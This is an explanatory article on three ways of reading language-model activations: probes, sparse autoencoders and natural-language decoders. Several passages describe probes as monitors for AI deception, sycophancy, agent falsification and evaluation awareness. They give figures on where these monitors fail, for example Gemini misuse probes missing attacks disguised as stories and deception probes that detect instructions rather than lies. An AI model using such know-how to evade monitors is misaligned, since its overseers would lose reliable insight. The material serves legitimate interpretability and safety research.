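# Probes, sparse feature dictionaries and natural-language decoders: how three ways of reading a language model's activations compare

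## What the three methods take in and give out

Activations are the long lists of numbers that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes as it turns input text into output text. They can carry information that never appears in the output, such as what the model has inferred about the user. Reading activations is one branch of interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models. Developers use it to audit a model before release or to find out why it did something odd.

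All three methods take a language model's activations as input and give a reading of them. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that gives a score for one question its maker chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for. A natural-language decoder is a second language model that takes in activations and either answers a question about them or describes them freely in words.

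### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it instead of replacing it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write one step as r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ), where r(ℓ) is the vector entering layer ℓ and Δ(ℓ) is what that layer adds. The running total is called the residual stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of this stream and later layers read them.

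An activation is the vector that the target model (the model under study) produces at one layer for one token. Its length depends on the model, and is 5,120 numbers for the version of Llama 2 Chat in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). A conversation of a thousand tokens in a model with forty layers yields forty thousand such vectors, so anyone who wants a reading must first choose a layer and a token. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that in studies of sentiment, probes worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the last.

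### Directions and superposition

Take a message to a chatbot: "Just off twelve hours on the ward, two patients kept pulling their lines out and I'm still behind on charting. What can I cook in ten minutes?" The writer never names a job, but most people would guess nurse. Suppose the target model makes the same guess and, to keep the arithmetic small, holds only three numbers per token. At the last token of the message its activation is

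h = (2, 1.5, 0)

A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. If (1, 0, 0) is the direction for "the user is a nurse", (0, 1, 0) for "the user is tired" and (0, 0, 1) for "the user has children", then h consists of 2 units of nurse, 1.5 of tired and none of children. The nurse component is the dot product of h and the nurse direction. We calculate it by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products, which gives 2×1 + 1.5×0 + 0×0 = 2. For a direction of length 1, the dot product equals the projection of h onto that direction.

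*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form. If properties with directions W₁, W₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . In the toy case, each direction lies along one coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect this in a real residual stream, because nothing in the architecture makes one coordinate special. A property such as "nurse" will usually be spread across many of the 5,120 numbers, so nobody can read an activation by looking at it.

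A model also has to represent far more properties than an activation has numbers. Suppose the toy has a fourth property, "the user is a doctor", with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Three-dimensional space can't hold a fourth direction at right angles to the other three, and this one partly overlaps with the nurse direction. Its dot product with h is 0.6×2 + 0×1.5 + 0.8×0 = 1.2, although "doctor" contributed nothing to h. This false signal is called interference, and storing more properties than there are dimensions is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, and if only a few properties are active at a time, they seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition arising in small networks trained on synthetic data, but said it was unclear how much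 of this carries over to real models.

Someone reading an activation can use a different vector from the one the model uses for storage. Reading "doctor" with (0, 0, 1.25) gives 0 on h, as it should, and 1 on a unit of "doctor". But the same vector also gives 1.25 on a unit of "has children". No set of reading vectors can remove all the interference when there are four properties in three dimensions.

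Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove this formally in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They separate linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of directions) from linear accessibility (a dot product recovers each weight). If at most k of m possible properties are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them all from about k·log(m/k) numbers, while a linear method needs roughly k²·log m. Adding a bias or a simple nonlinear step after the dot product does not help much. For a fixed k, the number of storable properties grows exponentially with the length of the activation in both cases, but the length a linear method needs grows faster as k increases. Probes and SAEs both read with dot products. A decoder is a deep nonlinear network, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations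 of LLM Activations*, suggest that theirs may in principle recover information that linear methods miss.

All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models store properties as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which every property has a direction, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version looks false because researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version has a great deal of support, but evidence for one property at one layer of one model does not establish it for other properties, layers or models. Results also depend on how the property is defined. In a model of the board game Othello, linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99 percent.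 A probe may therefore fail because its maker defined the property differently from the way the model stores it.

### The same activation through each interface

In practice, the methods differ in when someone has to pose the question and who turns the output into a claim. The examples below show what each method might return for the message from the ward, using invented figures and wording.

| Method | Moment of the question | Reading | Who supplies the meaning |
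|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Before training | "Nurse": 0.94 | Whoever labelled the training examples |
| SAE | After training, if at all | Feature 18204 at 2.0, feature 911 at 1.5 | Whoever labels the features |
| Question-answering decoder | At reading time | "The user is a nurse." | The decoder |
| Description decoder | None | "Tired hospital worker, probably a nurse, wants a fast recipe; a short list of dishes likely follows." | The decoder |

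A probe is trained on labelled activations, and its output means what the labels meant. The nurse probe can only return a low score for a teacher. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the residual stream, with one probe for each category against the rest. They reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) then ran a classifier on only the surface wording of the same conversations, with no language model involved, and got 0.92 to 0.98. The published accuracies are therefore equally compatible with a target model that has inferred what its user is like and one whose activations merely retain telling words. The nurse probe could likewise be responding only to words such as "ward" and "charting".

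An SAE learns its dictionary by reconstructing activations, without being given a question to answer. For h, it might return a strength of 2 on one feature and 1.5 on another, with each feature identified only by a number. A person or a model adds labels later by looking at the texts that activate each feature. If many of the texts for feature 18204 mention hospital shifts, the label might be "nursing". That label may be too specific, since the feature might respond to any talk of hospitals, whether or not the writer is a nurse. The dictionary may also have no feature for nurses. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that dictionaries can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect one by one, so it uses language models to label them.

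Decoders answer directly in words. *LatentQA* introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, on the grounds that probes return only a number or a single token. The main example is the decoder in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The target model first processes the ward message, and the researcher saves its activations. The decoder then gets a separate prompt containing the layer number, one placeholder per saved activation and a question in plain English. The software adds the saved vectors to the decoder's residual stream at the placeholders, just after the decoder's second layer. The researcher can ask "What is the user's job?" and then "Is the user tired?" without retraining the decoder.

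A description decoder takes only an activation, not a question. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the subject of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, pair the decoder with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes ordinary English as taking the place of an SAE's learned dictionary. The decoder may not mention the user's job, so a description that leaves out nursing is weak evidence that the model lacks that information.

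Decoding without a question also has an advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted claim is stronger evidence than a prompted one, because a decoder asked "Is the user a nurse?" can produce a plausible yes from the question itself. In their example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The decoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and people probably wouldn't have thought to ask about it.

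### Four criteria for judging a reading

**Generalisation** has three senses, and success in one does not imply success in the others. One is performance on new inputs. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that probes worked about as well when users implied their demographics ("as a mother") as when they stated them. On two existing conversation datasets, however, the probes in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) mostly beat simple baselines but scored low in absolute terms. The studies used different models and texts, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but it is a reason to test a probe on the kind of text it will be used on.

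Another sense concerns new questions, where a question-answering decoder has an obvious advantage over a probe. The last sense concerns altered copies of the target model, such as a version a company has fine-tuned (trained further) for its own purposes. Karvonen and colleagues found that their decoders could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, even though the decoders had not been trained on any fine-tuned model's activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned copies of four models, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest.

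**Transparency** means that a reading can be traced to a direction and tested by intervention. In the toy case, one can subtract 2 units of (1, 0, 0) from h, let the target model continue, and see whether its replies stop treating the user as a nurse. A probe and each SAE feature provide a vector for such a test, but a decoder does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their decoder is a black box, with no way to tell which part of an activation led to which statement.

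**Error** covers how often a reading is false and in what way. For methods that produce a score, a common summary is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two messages from nurses score 0.9 and 0.6 and two from other people score 0.7 and 0.2, the nurse's message scores higher in three of the four pairs of one nurse and one non-nurse, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

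For SAEs and NLAs, which rebuild the activation, the usual measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the mean activation, ‖·‖² is squared length and E is the average over many activations. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. Suppose h̄ = (1, 0.5, 0) and ĥ = (2, 1, 0). The squared error for h is 0.25 and its squared distance from the mean is 2. If h were typical, the FVE would be 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. FVE figures from different codebases may not be comparable. The researcher StefanHex warned in a forum post that some code divides error by variance for each sample and then averages the results, whereas the formula above averages before dividing.

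An NLA can have a good FVE and still write false descriptions. The NLAs in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 but still made fluent, false claims about the text, called confabulations, at a substantial rate. For example, given a passage on Korean history, one NLA named a historical source that was not in the passage.

Decoders can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which a decoder reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that. It might recover "ward" and "charting" and infer that the user is a nurse. The answer would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the target model had drawn the same conclusion. Conversely, if the user is a hospital porter and the target model has wrongly inferred that they are a nurse, "nurse" is an accurate reading of the activation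 even though it is false of the user.

**Calibration** means that stated confidence matches how often a method is right. If a probe is calibrated, about 80 percent of the messages it scores at 0.8 come from nurses. AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. An SAE strength of 2 is not a probability, and a sentence such as "probably a nurse" gives no figure to check. Researchers can count how often descriptions mention something, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 took a conversation for a test. They caution that a rate of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time, and recommend using such rates only to compare conditions.

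## Training and reading a probe

A trained linear probe consists of a weight vector w, as long as the activation, and a single number b, the bias. To read an activation h, one takes the dot product and adds the bias:

z = w·h + b

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns the score z into a number between 0 and 1, which people usually read as a probability. Suppose training on the question "Is the user a nurse?" produced w = (1, −0.4, 0.5) and b = −0.4. For the message from the ward, h = (2, 1.5, 0), so z = 1×2 − 0.4×1.5 + 0.5×0 − 0.4 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. A different training set would have produced different weights, and so a different number for the same message.

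### Writing the question and labelling examples

Whoever trains a probe first has to define the property precisely enough for two people to label a text the same way. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They asked GPT-4o to invent high- and low-stakes situations and write user messages for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7 or with confidence below 8. They checked some labels by hand and found good agreement, but the probe was still trained on GPT-4o's judgment of what counts as high stakes.

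The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for sycophancy, which in their data means agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29 percent of their negative examples, the reply agrees with a user who is right. Without those examples, a probe that detected any agreement could have scored perfectly. But Bajwa and Poesio did not measure how well their probes separate the two kinds of agreement, and they warn that the results may partly reflect replies that echo the user.

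### Choosing a layer, tokens and a pooling rule

The best layer for a probe can vary with the property being probed. The usual way to choose one is to train a quick probe on each layer and compare them by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the examples and testing on the rest. Of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that properties that take more processing become readable in later layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread in Gemma-2-2B, where probe scores rose most steeply at layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity.

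The choice of tokens to probe depends on where the evidence for the label appears and which tokens might give the label away. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token on its 113 datasets, which is the most common practice. The last token can carry information from everything before it. Bajwa and Poesio chose the tokens separately for each behaviour. Their deception examples open with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, so they excluded the instruction and probed only the reply. For high stakes, they used all the words of the message but dropped the template markers around them, which were the same in every example and made up 53 percent of the tokens.

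When a probe uses several tokens, its maker must choose how to combine them, which is called pooling. Let s_t = w·h_t be the score of token t before adding the bias. McKenzie and colleagues compared several pooling rules, and the table applies each one to an invented message of five tokens with scores 0, 0, 5, 0 and 1.

| Pooling rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all s_t | 1.2 |
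| Last token | s_T | 1 |
| Maximum | Largest s_t | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Largest average over k neighbouring tokens | 2.5 for k = 2 |
| Softmax | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t proportional to exp(s_t/φ) | 2.1 for φ = 5 |
| Attention | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t proportional to exp(q·h_t) and q learned | 3.1 if a = (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) |

Attention pooling learns a second vector, q, that determines how much each token counts. It was the best rule on McKenzie and colleagues' development data, though only slightly ahead of softmax and the mean. Bajwa and Poesio also found that rules using every token did best for high stakes, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on real conversations, against 0.69 for the last token. For sycophancy, the last token did best and the mean did worst. Their sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the signal from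 the one informative token.

### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression chooses the w and b that minimise

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b) is the probe's output for example i, and yᵢ is 1 if the label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". If the ward message carries the label "nurse", its output of 0.73 adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. If the label is "not a nurse", it adds 1.31. Training adjusts the weights until the total stops falling.

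The term λ‖w‖² penalises large weights, which helps because activations contain many numbers and training sets are often small. Bajwa and Poesio had activations of 4,096 numbers and 306 pairs of deception examples, a fifth of which they set aside for testing. When there are fewer examples than numbers in each activation, some w will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything.

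The difference-of-means method skips the fitting. It averages the activations of the positive examples, does the same for the negative ones and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose the nurses' messages average (2, 1, 0.4) and the others average (0.4, 1.2, 0.2). Then θ = (1.6, −0.2, 0.2), and the ward message scores θ·h = 2.9. The midpoint of the two averages scores 1.76, so the ward message falls on the nurses' side.

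Logistic regression is usually the better choice for detection. It accounts for how properties vary together, so it can cancel interference with a negative weight, whereas the difference-of-means direction θ includes everything that differs between the groups on average. With mean pooling, Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes reached an AUC of 0.774 on new conversations using logistic regression and 0.737 using difference of means. But their best sycophancy detector was a last-token difference-of-means probe, with an AUC of 0.879. They also cite earlier work on truthfulness in which difference of means did worse than logistic regression on a 7-billion-parameter model but about as well on larger ones.

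Difference of means suits closely matched pairs of examples, because whatever the two examples share cancels out. It is also quick enough to run on every layer, and it often gives a better direction for changing a model's behaviour, which is a separate test from detecting that behaviour.

### Setting the threshold

Acting on a score requires a threshold. The ward message, with its score of 0.73, counts as a nurse's at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. That score can be trusted as a probability only if nurses are about as common among real messages as they were in training. The maker should therefore set the threshold using held-out examples, which were not used to fit the weights, and consider how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

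Even when a probe's AUC is high, the share of cases it catches can depend heavily on the threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, using activations that GLM-4.7-Flash produced while processing transcripts of Gemini agents. The AUC was 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the transcripts containing falsification. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent, about a third as many.

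In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would produce far more false alarms than real detections.

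### Labels that stand for something else

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be what its maker intended. The nurse probe gives a weight of 0.5 to "the user has children". Logistic regression could produce this weight if the nurses in the training set mentioned their children more often. The direction for "the user is a doctor" was (0.6, 0, 0.8), and its dot product with w is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, the same as for one unit of "nurse", so this probe can't tell doctors from nurses. If the training set contained no doctors, the probe's maker would see high accuracy on held-out examples and have no reason to suspect a problem.

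Probes for deception have run into this in practice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common design in which both examples in a pair have the same true statement as the model's reply, but one follows an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be dishonest. The design leaves out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't use the statement's truth. The label therefore marks only whether the instruction was dishonest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes on replies that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the two instructions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also found that its probes detected the deceptive prompt, not whether the model had gone on to deceive. Such probes could help flag a model that is working under bad instructions, but a high score would not show that the model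 had lied.

Bajwa and Poesio's results fit this account. In one of their test sets, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the system prompt differs, as in training. Four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on it. In the other set, the prompt is the same but the replies differ, and the best probe reached only 0.706. However, they note that Apollo Research got 0.964 on that second set with a similar probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Training on instructions can evidently produce a probe that also works on lies, but the label doesn't guarantee it.

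Format can skew a probe's results in the same way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to show whether a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers typically train these probes on benchmark questions and real chat messages, which differ in both layout and purpose. Devbunova trained one this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote ordinary chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the conversational test items.

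When she trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2 percent and the probe recognised every conversational test item. This shows that the first probe relied on layout. It is weaker evidence that the second probe detects purpose, because the new training and test examples came from the same four sources, and the probe may have learned to recognise those sources instead.

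### Control tasks, shuffled labels and text-only baselines

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check for whether a probe has memorised its labels. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

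A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on randomly assigned ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer added a tenth of a point of accuracy on the real parts of speech, but it also gave the probe a far greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

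*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. A control is more informative if it keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. The control preserves this shortcut by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average AUC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position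 can't account for all of their performance.

A text-only baseline tests whether the label can be predicted from the wording alone, as it largely could for the user-attribute probes in the previous section. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses a naive Bayes classifier, whose only input is which words and pairs of words occur in a response. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar classifier earlier in the process, to remove training messages whose labels could be predicted from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Their probe still relied on some shortcuts. For example, it rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted "emergency".

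Passing these checks does not establish what a probe has learned. The deception probes trained on instructions would beat a text-only baseline applied to the replies, because the replies are identical. They would also beat shuffled labels, because the activations carry information about the instruction. Only examples in which the model is told to deceive but does not lie, or lies without being told to, can show whether a probe detects lying or the instruction to deceive.

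### Probes as monitors, and what they cost

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and tested them on six existing datasets, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. The mean AUC was above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55 percent. The researchers concluded that neither should act alone where false alarms would affect users, and they recommend using the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting also improved the probe significantly.

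Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed that deployment, trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on inputs unlike the training data, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99 percent of the attacks hidden in long prompts, because a few high-scoring tokens barely change the mean. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the mean is still about −1. Taking the maximum would find the attack, but with so many tokens, a few harmless ones are likely to score high too. One probe that used the maximum flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

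The researchers' preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens, with learned weights, and takes the highest window. Here is how it compared with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts:

| Error | Linear probe, mean pooling | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
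| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories by an AI | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted total | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The preferred probe performs nearly as well as the language model overall but misses twice as many attacks disguised as stories. Letting Flash decide the 8 percent of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. The preferred probe improves on the linear probe but is less transparent. It passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so no single direction in the target model's activations explains its output.

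Probes are attractive mainly because they require little computation. The target model computes its activations anyway, and the probe only has to multiply and add. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a monitor based on Llama-3.1-8B needs 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model. These comparisons leave out training, which can require a lot of computation. When Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts directly, the computation required rose 22-fold. The comparisons also apply only when the target model is already running on the text. Anyone who wants to probe stored conversations has to run the model on them again.

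A probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect. McKenzie and colleagues point out that developers must decide in advance which concepts to monitor and collect data for each, so any risk they overlook goes unmonitored. To catch Claude Opus 4.6's stray reply in Russian with a probe, somebody would have needed to train one for Russian beforehand.

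## Training a sparse dictionary and interpreting its features

Training an SAE requires only unlabelled activations, usually many millions from one layer of the target model, and no list of concepts. The dictionary could therefore contain a feature for Russian that nobody had thought to look for. Whether it does depends partly on settings chosen before training.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths, one for each feature, and the decoder turns those strengths back into an activation:

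f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each row of the matrix W is a reading vector, so the encoder works like m unlabelled linear probes. The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a constant vector. A feature's reading vector can differ from its direction, which lets the SAE cancel some interference between features.

The number of features, m, is usually much larger than the number of entries in h, so there are endless ways to rebuild h, and most of them use a great many features. Training has to favour the ones that use few. The L1 method does this by adding a penalty on the total strength:

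L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The directions must stay at a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction's length, without changing the reconstruction.

The TopK method doesn't need a penalty because it keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to 0. It trains only on the reconstruction error. Qwen-Scope, a published collection of dictionaries for Qwen models, uses k = 50. Gemma Scope, a similar collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses a third method, JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to 0.

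### One activation, several decompositions

The message from the tired nurse had the activation h = (2, 1.5, 0). Suppose an SAE has learned three directions: (1, 0, 0) for "nurse", (0, 1, 0) for "tired" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "tired nurse".

If the SAE can use two features, "nurse" at 2 and "tired" at 1.5 reconstruct h exactly. If it can use only one, the best choice is the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with h. That is "tired nurse", at 0.6×2 + 0.8×1.5 = 2.4, compared with 2 for "nurse" and 1.5 for "tired". The reconstruction is 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.44, 1.92, 0). Its squared error is 0.49, which leaves 7.8 percent of h's squared length (6.25) unexplained.

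An L1 penalty gives yet another answer, because it depends on the features' total strength, not their number. "Nurse" at 0.875 and "tired nurse" at 1.875 also rebuild h exactly. Their strengths add up to 2.75, compared with 3.5 for "nurse" and "tired", so the penalty is lower for the overlapping pair.

| Setting | "Nurse" | "Tired" | "Tired nurse" | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
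| At most two features | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0% |
| At most one feature | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 7.8% |
| L1, λ = 0.4 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.8% |
| L1, λ = 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39.2% |

The L1 rows also show a side effect called shrinkage, in which the penalty pushes strengths below the values that would rebuild h best. TopK avoids this. The table gives the best strengths for a fixed dictionary. A real encoder only approximates them because it computes all its strengths in a single pass.

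None of these decompositions is false, but someone looking only at the "nurse" feature would find it active in two rows and inactive in the other two, even though the activation is the same in all four.

### Choosing width, sparsity and layer

A dictionary's width is the number of features it contains. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a dictionary with too few features must leave concepts out or use one feature for several concepts, while one with too many ends up with features that never activate or several features for the same concept. The right width for a real layer is unknown, because nobody knows how many concepts the layer holds.

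Published dictionaries for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 have 16,384 or 131,072 features for activations of 3,584 numbers. The larger one needs about 940 million weights in its encoder and decoder for a single layer. Trying a probe on every layer takes little compute, but every layer needs its own SAE, so most people use layers for which someone else has already trained one.

Sparsity makes readings short enough for a person to take in, since typically fewer than 1 percent of features are active on a given token. However, Zhang and Wang found that sparser dictionaries tend to concentrate more of their total strength in a few features, in 17 of the 18 combinations of width and design that they tested on GPT-2 Small. They leave open whether stricter sparsity separates concepts more finely or mostly suppresses the weaker features.

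Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the few features that carry most of the strength were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. A quality score that counts every feature equally will therefore make a dictionary look better than it is in use.

### Writing a label and scoring it

To label a feature, a researcher runs the target model on a large body of text, collects the passages where the feature is strongest and looks for what they have in common. A language model, called the explainer, usually does this last step. A typical example is on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature in many dictionaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled feature 8970 in a dictionary for layer 32 of Qwen3-32B "clamping".

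A label based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly can be too narrow. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *DECODE* by sorting a feature's activating passages into four bands by activation strength and taking five from each.

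A label is a prediction about which texts will activate the feature, so researchers can score it on texts the explainer has not seen. Kim and colleagues use three scores, each running from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing:

- Detection: a language model reads the label and a set of passages, and decides which passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the model sees activating passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature or random ones.
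- Embedding: software measures how similar in meaning the label is to each passage, and the score is the AUC for separating activating passages from the others.

Suppose feature 18204 has the label "nursing" but activates only on the names of shifts, such as "nights" and "twelve hours". The label might score well on detection, since most of the passages are about hospital work. It would score badly on fuzzing, because it fits "charting" as well as it fits "twelve hours". Kim and colleagues interpret high detection with low fuzzing as a sign that the explainer identified the topic but not the particular tokens.

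The choice of test passages can make a label's score meaningless. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so it would not test a label that mentions only Socrates. The sample has to include passages that activate the feature.

### How labels fail

A low score can result from a problem with the dictionary or with the label. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool for finding out which, and applied it to all 16,384 features of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. Three language models wrote a label for each feature, and the tool displays how closely the labels agree, their scores and the passages that activate the feature. An expert judges a small sample, and a classifier trained on those judgments predicts the expert's judgments for the rest.

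Their categories separate faults in the label from faults in the feature. In the first case, the feature has a clear pattern that the explainers overlooked, either in spelling (such as a shared prefix) or in context (such as a shared topic or tone), and a better prompt may produce a better label. In the second, the feature responds to passages with nothing visible in common, and no label will fix that. Agreement between explainers is useful evidence here but not proof, because language models can share biases, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

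*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the starting evidence matters. Its agent, a language model that can run its own experiments, writes a label and revises it for up to ten rounds. To score a label, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so 90 percent on one and 60 percent on the other gives 72.

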